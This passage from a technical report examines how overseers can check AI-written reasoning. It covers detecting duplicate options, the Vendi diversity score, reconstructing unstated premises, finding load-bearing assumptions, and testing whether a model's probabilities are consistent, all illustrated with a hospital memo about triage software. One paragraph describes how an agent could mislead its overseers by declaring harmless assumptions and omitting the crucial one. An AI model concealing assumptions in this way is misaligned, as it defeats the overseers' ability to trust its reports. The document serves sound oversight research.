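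### Entailment in both directions

A checker can also ask a model whether A entails B and whether B entails A, the test that Heldring and Torres use for shared premises. Options must first be rewritten as statements, such as "the hospital hires more radiologists". To sort a whole list, the checker can compare each statement with one member of every existing group. The statement joins a group if the two entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none.

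This test separates the kettlebell from the jump rope, since making one doesn't entail making the other. But it also separates the two fruit ideas, because someone can eat plenty of fruit and no vegetables. Even a small extra detail breaks the equivalence. "Hiring costs too much" doesn't entail "hiring costs 12 million, which is too much", though a reader should count them as one reason.

The answer can also depend on facts that neither statement contains. M4's first two options are equivalent only if radiologists are the only people who read scans at this hospital. Some hospitals also train radiographers, who take the scans, to read them. The model therefore needs the memo as well as the two statements.

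If a model answers each of the two questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it recognises a real duplicate only 81% of the time. It may also answer inconsistently, matching A with B and B with C but not A with C, in which case the groups depend on the order of the list.

### Matching reasons to key points

Key point analysis summarises a large collection of arguments, such as survey responses, as a short list of key points with the number of arguments that match each one. If two of a memo's reasons match the same key point, they may be duplicates. M5 and M6, for example, would both match "recruitment costs too much". This method is less sensitive to differences in detail than two-way entailment, but the result depends on how broad the key points are. A key point as broad as "the alternatives have drawbacks" would match almost any objection in the memo.

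Even key points written by people can overlap. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) examined ArgKP21, a standard collection of arguments and key points. They asked annotators to keep as few key points as possible without losing a distinct idea. The annotators kept 52.5% of the collection's human-written key points and 95.2% of those written by a language model, Qwen3-235B. The test covered only three topics.

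The absolute figures depend on how readily an annotator merges ideas. For mandatory childhood vaccination, one annotator reduced five key points to two: vaccination saves lives, and children shouldn't suffer from preventable diseases. The annotator merged the other three, that vaccination works, protects other people and stops disease from spreading, into "saves lives". That is debatable, because protecting other people answers parents who say the choice should be theirs, but saving their own child's life doesn't answer them in the same way.

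The matches between arguments and key points were also unreliable. Annotators accepted 68% of the matches in ArgKP21 and 86% of the model's. They also found that, for one topic, about two thirds of the arguments that supposedly matched no key point did match one. A checker that relied on such matches would merge different reasons and miss repeated ones.

These three methods would all miss the shared theory behind the ten safety papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine. To catch it, a checker has to list what each reason relies on and look for a source or assumption that appears more than once.

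### The Vendi score

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct items a list effectively contains, whereas the methods so far look for particular duplicates. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), adapting a measure ecologists use for species diversity.

To compute the score for n items, put their similarities in an n × n table K, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself. Divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

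Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where an eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing to the sum. The score is 1 if all the items are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar.

Suppose a memo has three options, of which the first two are identical and the third is unrelated to them. The table of similarities is

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
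| Option 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After division by 3, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In a simple case like this, they are each distinct option's share of the list. The entropy is (2/3) ln(3/2) + (1/3) ln 3, or about 0.637, and its exponential is about 1.89.

The score is less than 2 because it also depends on how evenly the items are spread. If nine of ten options were identical and the tenth were unrelated, the eigenvalues would be 0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros, and the score would be 1.38, although the list would still contain two distinct options. An overseer therefore can't use the score to count the alternatives a memo considered.

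*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a diversity score can measure: the number of categories, how evenly items are spread among them, and how different the categories are. It compares 21 embedding-based measures, which can give very different scores to the same data. The most common one, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several others on all three. The test sets had 10,000 items each, so the results may not carry over to a memo with five options.

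There is some evidence that the Vendi score reflects human judgment. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), five experts compared sets of research proposals, and the score matched their judgment of which set was more diverse in 87% of cases. But the score is usually computed from embeddings, so like them it doesn't reliably separate wording from meaning.

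### How often models repeat ideas

Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked each model for ten ideas in each of 99 separate conversations. They measured duplication in two ways. First, they linked ideas whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.80 and counted each linked group as one idea. Second, they had a model label every idea by its purpose, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, and counted the different combinations of labels.

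| Source of up to 990 ideas | Share of unique ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.8% | 208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1% | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 68 |

Both measures show much more duplication among the models' ideas than among people's, but the most repetitive model differs between them. The gap also depends on pool size. In random pools of 100 ideas, 99.3% of people's ideas and 86.4% of GPT-4o's were unique. In a larger pool, each idea has more chances to match another, and a chain of similar ideas can link two that have little in common.

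The models repeated themselves mostly across conversations. Within a single conversation, GPT-4o covered new categories at almost exactly the same rate as a person did. So these results don't show that one memo's list of options will contain more duplicates than a person's list would. They matter more to an overseer who combines options from several memos.

Asking a different model each time helps less than one might expect. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), twelve models from four companies read scientific papers and proposed hypotheses that would extend them. Each model proposed ten hypotheses per paper, without seeing its earlier answers. The table shows the average Vendi score of sets of ten hypotheses.

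| Ten hypotheses from | Materials science papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| One model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The last row is a better baseline than ten. Hypotheses about different materials science papers had an average similarity of 0.39, and ten items that all have that similarity to one another have a Vendi score of only about 6.65. Models that read the same paper well should also agree to some extent. But an overseer who asks ten models and gets the same suggestion from most of them shouldn't treat it as ten independent votes, which would raise a 50% probability to over 99.9% if each vote doubled the odds.

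Letting models talk to one another doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Tong and colleagues had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal, then used the Vendi score to measure the diversity of proposals from many discussions. When the groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. If an overseer wants different options, it is probably better to collect them separately before any discussion.

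Instructions can make a model's options much more varied. Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o conversation a different ordinary persona, such as a dairy farmer or a retired accountant. They had it write short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expand them. The number of combinations rose from 89 to 264, more than the 208 from people. An overseer could ask for options in the same way before a model writes its memo. The experiment didn't establish whether the additional ideas were good, though, and a model told to make its options differ may add some that nobody would seriously consider.

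### Repetition in debates

Lai measured repetition in eight-turn debates between GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Annotators examined pairs of arguments from the same debate. After weighting the sample to represent all the debates in each language, Lai estimated that 21% of the English pairs and 17% of the Chinese pairs were substantive repetition. If partial repetition and extension also count, the figures are 56% and 55%.

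Telling the speakers in a debate to add a new argument, example or consequence made their later arguments less similar to earlier ones. In English, it also raised a model judge's rating of argument development by 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. Repetition in a debate can therefore depend partly on how the speakers are prompted.

Highly similar arguments were often not redundant. Lai sampled 200 pairs from the most similar tenth and had a model label the later argument's role in each. Only 28.5% were redundant restatements, while 35% were rebuttals and 36.5% refined or extended the earlier point. A rebuttal tends to use many of the same words as its target. Lai spot-checked only 20 of the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a checker that reported every similar pair would raise many false alarms.

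### Options that differ only in execution

Hiring permanent radiologists and hiring agency radiologists are the same option if the board is choosing between people and software, but different options if it has already decided to hire. Similarly, a company deciding whether to make connected equipment at all could treat the kettlebell and the jump rope as one idea, but its designers could not.

A checker can test such a pair by asking whether each reason for or against one option applies equally to the other. If the reason in M5 for rejecting permanent staff is that their salaries would commit the hospital for years, that reason doesn't apply to agency staff, and the memo needs a separate reason to reject them. If every reason applies equally, the memo has one option with two variants. Embeddings can't make this distinction because they don't depend on the decision, but a prompt to a model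 can describe the decision.

### One option inside another

If a hospital can also train radiographers to read scans, "hire more people who can read scans" is a broader option than "hire more radiologists". Hiring radiologists entails hiring people who can read scans, but the reverse doesn't hold. Rejecting the broader option therefore rejects the narrower one too, but a memo that shows only that radiologists are too expensive hasn't ruled out hiring radiographers.

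Combined options need more care. "Buy the software and hire two radiologists" entails "buy the software", but it is a real rival to buying the software and hiring nobody. The checker should therefore write out what each option excludes before testing for entailment.

One reason can also entail another. Suppose "the software missed no strokes in a large trial" multiplies the odds that it is safe by 4.5, and "the software missed few strokes in that trial" multiplies them by 3. The first entails the second, so together they multiply the odds by 4.5, not 13.5. A reader who starts at even odds should reach 82%, but would reach 93% by counting both.

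### Repetition that helps the reader

A writer who answers an objection on page 12 may need to restate a claim from page 3. The restatement, like a summary, makes a long report easier to follow without making its argument look stronger.

Repetition matters if the text presents the repeated item as an addition. Numbered lists, separate rows in a scoring table and phrases such as "a further reason" all encourage the reader to count the item again. M4, for example, lists recruitment as two of its three options. A useful report of redundancy would quote both versions and the words that present them as separate, so that the overseer can decide whether to count them once.

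## Unargued assumptions on which the conclusion depends

The fourth defect in the hospital memo is an unstated assumption that the software sorts scans accurately enough to be safe. Finding it involves recovering what the text leaves unsaid and working out which assumptions, stated or unstated, the conclusion needs. A checker can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, because most of what a text leaves unsaid is harmless and some of the assumptions the conclusion needs are stated.

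### Arguments with missing premises

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella" omits the premise that people should take umbrellas when the report predicts rain.

Writers usually leave premises out because readers already accept them. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) collects less innocent reasons from earlier research. Speakers prefer not to state reasons they suspect are weak. In a study of Italian campaign slogans, voters mostly let disputable claims pass when the slogans only implied them, but objected when pilot versions stated them outright. Writing down a missing premise may therefore help an overseer even before anyone tests it.

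Arguments often leave premises unstated. Ryu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstruct 3,175 arguments, and on average about 41% of an argument's premises were implicit. In 1,520 arguments by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the average was 38%, or about three and a half implicit premises per 333 words. At that rate, a fifteen-page report would have nearly 80, too many for an overseer to examine one by one.

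### Filling the gap with a model and a solver

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), an early benchmark from 2018, tests whether a system can pick the right warrant, a statement that explains why a premise supports a claim. Each of its 1,970 items has a premise, a claim and two candidate warrants. In one item, the premise is that a reader looks forward to the comments under articles, and the claim is that comment sections have not failed. The right warrant is that comments are a welcome distraction from work, and the wrong one is that they always distract the reader from work. The benchmark leaves out the hardest part of checking a real report, which is noticing that a warrant is missing and writing it without candidates to choose from.

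Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, combine a model that writes missing premises with a solver that tests them:

1. The model, DeepSeek v3.2, receives a premise and a claim and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a program turns the graph into a logical formula.
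3. An embedding model treats parts of the formulas as the same if their wording is similar enough, so "tiger walks" can match "tiger moves". Another model marks parts that conflict, such as a tiger walking and a tiger sleeping.
4. A solver tests whether the premises now entail the claim.

They tested this on ARCT and on ANLI, a collection of very short stories with the middle missing. In one story, Jane is a piano teacher, and she spends the morning with coffee and a book. The missing part is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table shows how often the solver found that the claim followed. Each row covers 250 cases from each dataset, and in all of them the claim was supposed to follow.

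| Premises added | ARCT | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One from the model | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Two from the model | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| Three from the model | 56.0% | 71.6% |

As the second row shows, adding the premise that the dataset counts as correct made almost no difference, while the model's premises helped a lot. This is probably because the solver can connect two sentences only if their wording is close enough, and the model wrote its premises as a chain from one to the other. If so, the scores partly measure how well the wording matches. Because the matching is loose, a positive result also isn't a proof. For example, Jane's free morning makes her coffee and book more likely but doesn't entail them.

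A system that always answered "follows" would score 100% in that table. Feng and Hunter also ran a balanced test that included misleading premises. On ARCT, with three added statements, the best F1 was 0.58 for recognising that a claim followed and 0.72 for recognising that it didn't.

Their later paper, Feng and Hunter (2026), *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, uses 420 pairs of statements from a corpus of 112 short argumentative texts. The pairs are split equally between support, conflict and no relation, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The pipeline was right 43% of the time without implicit premises and 51% with one. Accuracy peaked at 55.5% with a chain of four statements and fell slightly with longer chains. But the researchers told the model in advance whether the first statement supported or contradicted the second, and had it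 write nothing for unrelated pairs. An overseer doesn't have those labels and needs to know whether the support is real.

Long chains can also attribute beliefs to an author that the author may not hold. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. Asked for one premise to connect the two, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is probably what the author meant. Asked for six, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage health, and so on. The author may believe none of this, so a critic who refuted the point about harmful gases could be refuting the model's addition rather than the author's argument.

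### The premise that closes every gap

Ryu and colleagues make arguments valid by adding an all-purpose premise, "if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true". This premise would make the memo's argument valid too, but the overseer would learn nothing from it. A solver therefore can't distinguish a good reconstruction from an empty one, and a checker needs another rule to decide which implicit premises are worth reporting.

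Pastor and Oostdijk require most reconstructions to fit an argumentation scheme, one of the common patterns of everyday argument that the philosopher Douglas Walton and others have catalogued. In one tweet from their collection, the writer cites Birx's word as the reason to believe that a vaccine was not proven to prevent infection. This fits the scheme that if a person in a position to know about a subject asserts something about it, the assertion is true. The tweet includes Birx's assertion but leaves out the premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. That premise is informative because a reader could doubt it. The researchers still test for entailment, but only to make sure that no step is missing.

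Another of their schemes, the argument from a goal, reveals the gap in the memo. It has two premises, that the goal is desirable and that the action achieves it. The memo's goal is to cope with more scans without harming patients, and the action is to buy the software. The memo never claims that the software would achieve this goal, so the missing premise is the one about accuracy. The memo can also be read as an argument by elimination, whose premises are that the list of options is complete and that there is reason to reject all but one. This reading has no premise about accuracy, but it prompts the checker to ask whether the list is complete. A checker should therefore try more than one scheme.

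Stating the connecting premise as a general rule also helps, because a reader can then look for counterexamples. One tweet says that a woman caught the illness she was vaccinated against, "ergo, its not a classic vaccine". The researchers add the premise that if *someone* catches the illness they were vaccinated against, it is not a classic vaccine. For the memo, the rule might be that a hospital should buy whichever option it can afford, and the obvious objection is that an affordable option might be unsafe.

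But a rule that is too general misrepresents the writer. Ryu and colleagues list this among the faults their judge model checks for, with the example of turning "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" into a claim about all medicines. Attributing an unstated premise to someone always risks distorting their argument into one that is easier to attack. A fair checker would use the general rule only to find the weakest premise that supports the memo's conclusion, and would attribute that premise to the memo. Here, it is that this software is accurate enough for this hospital.

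*ReviewScore* gives trivial premises less weight. Its annotators rated each premise in a peer reviewer's criticism from 1 to 5 for truth and from 0 to 2 for how far it was from trivial. Suppose a criticism has a trivial premise rated 5 for truth, a substantial one rated 2, and one in between rated 4. The plain average is 3.7. With weights of 0, 2 and 1, the average is 2.7, because the trivial premise no longer offsets the weak one. What counts as trivial depends on the audience, which in *ReviewScore* was computer science undergraduates. A radiologist and a finance director would probably set different weights for the memo's premises.

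People often disagree about what a text leaves unsaid. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three annotators read each of 1,482 tweets, after months of work on the instructions. Their agreement on whether a tweet had an implicit premise or conclusion was 0.516, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It seems easier to judge a premise that someone else has proposed. When two annotators rated implicit premises for Pirozelli and colleagues, they gave the same score 95% of the time. The average score was 2.86 out of 3, though the texts were short textbook arguments. A checker could therefore propose the missing premise and ask the writer to accept, reject or reword it.

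### The removal test

A checker can test in two ways whether a conclusion depends on an assumption. One is to remove the assumption from the argument and ask whether the conclusion still follows. The other is to suppose that the assumption is false and ask how far the conclusion's probability falls.

The first version works well on the memo's list of options. Let *n* mean that the department needs a new way of handling scans, *r* that it should recruit and *s* that it should buy the software. The core of the argument is

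n; if n, then r or s; not r; therefore s.

Without the second premise, M4, a solver finds that *s* could be false, so the conclusion depends on M4. If we add a third option, *o*, which is to send some scans to another hospital, the premises support only "*s* or *o*". The memo's recommendation therefore depends on the unargued assumption that there is no third option.

A mapping system can easily overlook an unargued assumption of this kind because the text states it. Pirozelli and colleagues publish a map of an argument about thieves who could have fled by only two corridors. A guard in the long corridor saw nothing, so the thieves must have taken the short one. The system added five implicit premises, all about whether a well-trained guard would have been awake and noticed the thieves. It added nothing about why there were only two ways out.

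Removing a premise shows how many routes to the conclusion depend on it. A premise is load-bearing if every proof of the conclusion uses it. Ryu and colleagues have a solver delete premises that no valid proof uses, but the remaining premises are not all load-bearing, because one proof might use a premise that another doesn't. Linked premises are therefore load-bearing, and convergent ones usually aren't. For example, if four convergent premises are each 80% likely to be true, removing one lowers the chance that at least one is true only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

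As with the solver's other tests, the checker has to deal with contradictions first. Otherwise, after the checker dropped M4, M10 would still follow from the contradictory budget claims, and the solver would wrongly report that M10 doesn't depend on the list of options.

The checker can't test the claim about accuracy by dropping it, because the claim isn't in the memo. The formulas above have no symbol for it, and the argument they represent is valid. The checker has to use the second version instead and suppose that the software sends strokes to the back of the queue. The recommendation is then no longer justified, but a person or a model has to recognize this, because the solver has no information about strokes.

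Testing assumptions one at a time can miss those that can substitute for each other. If the memo cited two trials of the software, the case for its accuracy might still hold if one trial were discounted, but not if both were. The checker should also negate any assumption the two trials share, such as that their patients resembled this hospital's.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable

The negation version comes from military planning. In a 1993 RAND report for the US Army, Dewar and three colleagues called an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the plan. Dewar later called such assumptions "load-bearing". One assumption behind the Army's concept for future warfare was that it would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent a great deal on preparing for this, but the assumption wasn't important by this test, because the Army's plans would stand if it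 had to fight alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole concept would be in doubt if they weren't.

The team found 23 assumptions in that concept, 15 stated and 8 unstated. Of the report's examples, only the unstated ones were arguably important. This is one case, but it suggests that a plan's list of assumptions can be a poor guide to where it might fail.

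To find unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look for choices and ask what would have to be true of the world for each choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" is a useful place to start because the Army could have stressed defence, whereas "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is less useful because nobody would plan the opposite. If the planners don't discuss what to do if an assumption fails, that is further evidence that they took it for granted. In the memo, the choice is to let software decide which scans doctors read first, with no plan for what to do if it gets the order wrong.

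Even the load-bearing assumptions are too numerous to report in full. For example, the memo's recommendation also depends on the hospital having electricity. Planners using assumption-based planning therefore look for load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period could make them false. The method's authors advise against shortening the list before checking for vulnerability, because the most dangerous assumptions may be judgments that an organisation has come to treat as facts.

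Probabilities can combine the two conditions. Let A be an assumption and C the claim that the recommendation is right. Becoming certain of A would raise the probability of C by

P(C | A) − P(C) = P(not A) × [P(C | A) − P(C | not A)].

The first factor measures how vulnerable the assumption is, and the second measures how much the conclusion depends on it. Suppose an overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that the software is accurate enough, and that buying it has a 70% chance of being right if it is accurate enough and a 2% chance otherwise. The overall chance that buying is right is 56.4%, and certainty about accuracy would add 13.6 percentage points. The assumption that staff can finish training within a year might also be 80% likely, but if its failure reduced the chance that buying is right only from 58% to 50%, certainty about it would add just 1.6 points. A reliable electricity supply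 is essential but almost certain already, so certainty about it would add almost nothing. The inputs are guesses, but they only need to be good enough to put accuracy near the top of the list.

Once the list is short, Dewar recommends three kinds of response. The first is a signpost, or warning sign, which for the memo could be the number of urgent scans that the software marks as routine. The second is a shaping action, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. This could be testing the software on the hospital's old scans before buying it. The third is a hedging action, which prepares for failure and could be a rule that a doctor looks at every scan within a day.

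The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term result can prove the value of a planning method, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. A more direct test of a checker would be to delete the defence of a key assumption from a sound report and see whether that assumption appears near the top of the list.

### Asking writers to declare their assumptions

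Checkers would have fewer assumptions to recover if writers declared them. Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, proposes a format for the records of AI agents that do scientific research. An agent must back each claim in an argument with cited evidence, other claims or a declared assumption. For each assumption, it must explain the assumption's role and why it is plausible. Software can check that the explanation exists but not whether it is good. Pratt hopes that having to write an explanation will make the agent think about the assumption, and that a bad explanation will at least be visible to later readers.

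Pratt wants agents to record mainly the assumptions that the argument needs and that some readers might contest. These criteria are close to Dewar's combination of load-bearing and vulnerable. The assumptions worth recording also change over time. Biologists no longer need to state that the protein AKT1, once activated, can modify other proteins, but they may need to state that activated AKT1 was present in the cells they studied.

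In a worked example with invented data, an agent decides whether to use A549, a lung cancer cell line, in a two-week pilot experiment. The experiment makes sense only if A549 cells need the gene MYC to multiply. A study found this in four other lung cancer lines, so the agent declares the assumption that no known result makes A549 an exception. It admits that nobody has searched the literature systematically, and writes that its verdict "does not stand" without this assumption. As a fallback, it suggests testing two cell lines in parallel at about twice the cost. An overseer can therefore see in one record that the verdict depends on the assumption and how to hedge against it.

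Declared assumptions also need checking, even in a record as careful as this one. The lack of known exceptions is good evidence that A549 isn't an exception only if somebody would have noticed one, and the agent has just admitted that nobody looked properly.

Pratt has yet to test the format with working research groups. The format's main weakness is that an agent can declare only the assumptions it is aware of. An agent that wanted to mislead could also declare a dozen harmless assumptions and leave out the one that matters. Dewar suggests showing the list to outsiders with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", and reports that they often add critical ones. An overseer could similarly have a second model list a report's assumptions before it sees the writer's own list. If the memo's writer had declared only the budget and the cost of training, accuracy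 might first appear in the second list.

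## Comparing a model's answers to related questions

The checks so far look for defects in a finished text. An overseer can also ask the model that wrote the text related questions and compare its answers. This is a consistency check, which tests whether the answers can all be right without the overseer having to know which ones are. It can reveal problems that don't appear in the text. Suppose the overseer of the hospital memo asks how likely the software is to be accurate enough to be safe, and the model answers 70%. Asked in a separate conversation how likely the software is not to be accurate enough, the model answers 50%. The two answers add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be right. Neither number is in the memo, but the conflict is a good reason to doubt a recommendation that depends on the software's accuracy.

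### Asking fresh copies of the model

Each question should be asked in a new conversation. Otherwise, a model that had just answered 70% could get 30% for the opposite question by subtracting from 100%, and the match wouldn't show whether its answers are consistent when the questions are asked separately.

Let A be the claim that the software is accurate enough, and B the claim that staff can finish their training within a year. The table shows some constraints that probability theory places on the answers, with hypothetical answers from the memo's writer.

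| Constraint | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 and 0.5 | Violated, since the sum is 1.2 |
| P(A) ≥ P(A and B) | 0.7 and 0.6 | Satisfied |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 | Violated, since the product is 0.42 |
| P(A) stays the same when the question is reworded | 0.7 and 0.7 | Satisfied |

Claim A must be at least as probable as "claims A and B" because A is true whenever both are. If a model is 90% confident that all four of a memo's linked premises are true, it should therefore give each of them a probability of at least 90%.

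The questions need careful wording. "The hospital should buy the software" and "the hospital should hire radiologists" are not opposites, because both could be false. Every copy of the model also needs the same facts, since a copy that knows about a failed trial should be less confident than one that doesn't. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving every copy the same role too, such as forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's answers should agree across roles.

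### What a violation shows

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this kind of test for models whose decisions people can't judge one by one. In their example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It should then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament otherwise. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

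The researchers tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people. It scores each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. In 200,000 such positions, these changes moved the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Playing the program's recommended move should also leave its evaluation about the same. In one position from a master-level game, the program's estimate of its winning chances fell from 68% to zero after its recommended move, because the move allowed the opponent to checkmate.

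A short test can easily miss failures this rare. At a rate of 0.6%, a random sample of 100 positions would contain no failures 55% of the time. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they used a search algorithm to look for positions where the scores disagreed. An overseer should likewise choose questions that seem likely to expose a conflict.

A violation, like a contradiction in a text, doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be wrong. If a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.5, the correct probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.9.

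When a model's direct answer differs from the one it reached in smaller steps, either may be more accurate. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared two systems that sorted 1,000 user requests into 150 types, both directly and by choosing a broad category and then a type within it. Multiplying the probabilities from the two steps should reproduce the direct ones, but the results often differed. Working in steps made one system, Jev, 22.9 percentage points less accurate and the other, Laya, 21.3 points more accurate.

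### The betting measure

The size of a violation can be measured by how much the model would lose if it bet on its probabilities. Each probability is the price at which the model will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. A model that prices A at 0.7 and not-A at 0.5 will pay 1.2 for the two bets together. Exactly one of them pays out, so the model gets back 1 and always loses 0.2. If the prices added up to 0.8 instead, someone could buy both bets from the model, and it would again lose 0.2. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book.

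A set of probabilities is called coherent if some probability distribution fits it. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is not coherent, and Andrews proposes this theorem as a basis for testing models. Searching for the best Dutch book therefore tests all the constraints on a set of answers at once.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define incoherence as the largest profit that someone betting against the model can guarantee per unit staked. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for claim i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let bᵢ be the stake on the claim, with a negative number for a bet against it. The measure is

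max over b of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) ], where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

For prices of 0.7 and 0.5, the best choice is to stake 0.5 against each claim, which guarantees a profit of 0.1. The measure also shows how far the answers are from coherence. If the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one answer, the smallest adjustment that makes these answers coherent is to 0.6 and 0.4, a change of 0.1 to each.

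The measure can also detect conflicts that don't show up when answers are compared two at a time. Suppose exactly one of three options is best for the hospital, and the model's probabilities of being best are 0.5 for the software, 0.4 for recruitment and 0.3 for sending scans elsewhere. Any two of these add up to less than 1, but all three add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Betting a third of a unit against each option guarantees a profit of about 0.067.

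Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a different betting measure that gives more weight to violations near 0 and 1. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, it is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs miss 1 by 0.1. But this measure gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The higher score for the second pair makes sense if the difference between a 1% chance and an 11% chance matters a lot, as it would if the claim were that the software misses strokes.

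### How far consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka and colleagues extended the 2023 work by testing whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They asked several language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, about events after the models' training data ended. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows the correlation between the size of forecasters' violations and their Brier scores for some of the ten checks. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

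| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

So the checks range from strong predictors of a forecaster's accuracy to almost useless ones. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The sample of forecasters was small, and the relationship between consistency and accuracy is probably due in part to stronger models being better at both.

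Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship among 15 models that forecast the next day's stock returns, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and the Brier score. Incoherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

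*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models were not always more consistent than smaller ones, and that models from several families did badly on negation.

These correlations compare models with one another. They can help an overseer choose which model should write a memo, but they don't show that a particular consistent answer is right.

Making answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusts its forecasts to remove any conflict between them. If the model gave a probability of 0.7 that a piece of software is safe and 0.5 that it is unsafe, the system would change the first to about 0.6, which would be only slightly less wrong if the software were unsafe. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably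 more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

### Questions without an answer key

Unlike forecasts, many of the questions in policy and safety arguments will never have outcomes. ACCoRD, one of the benchmarks described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model answers such questions consistently. Separate copies of the model give probabilities or preferences, and the benchmark checks whether their answers satisfy a constraint, such as that A is at least as probable as "A and B".

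One constraint on preferences is that a model which prefers the software to recruitment, and recruitment to sending scans elsewhere, should prefer the software to sending scans elsewhere. If it instead prefers sending scans elsewhere to the software, someone could offer it a series of swaps that leads back to the option it started with, and it would pay a little for each swap.

Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types for ACCoRD, and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 themselves, and only these count towards the index. The checks matter because a faulty constraint would penalise a model for consistent answers. For example, a claim and its generated "negation" might both be false.

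On ACCoRD's scale, random guessing scores 0 and perfect consistency scores 100. As of August 2026, even the highest-scoring models were well below 100, and the researchers were very uncertain about when models would reach it. Cooper and colleagues conclude that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people shouldn't trust its reasoning on them by default.

### High scores without knowledge

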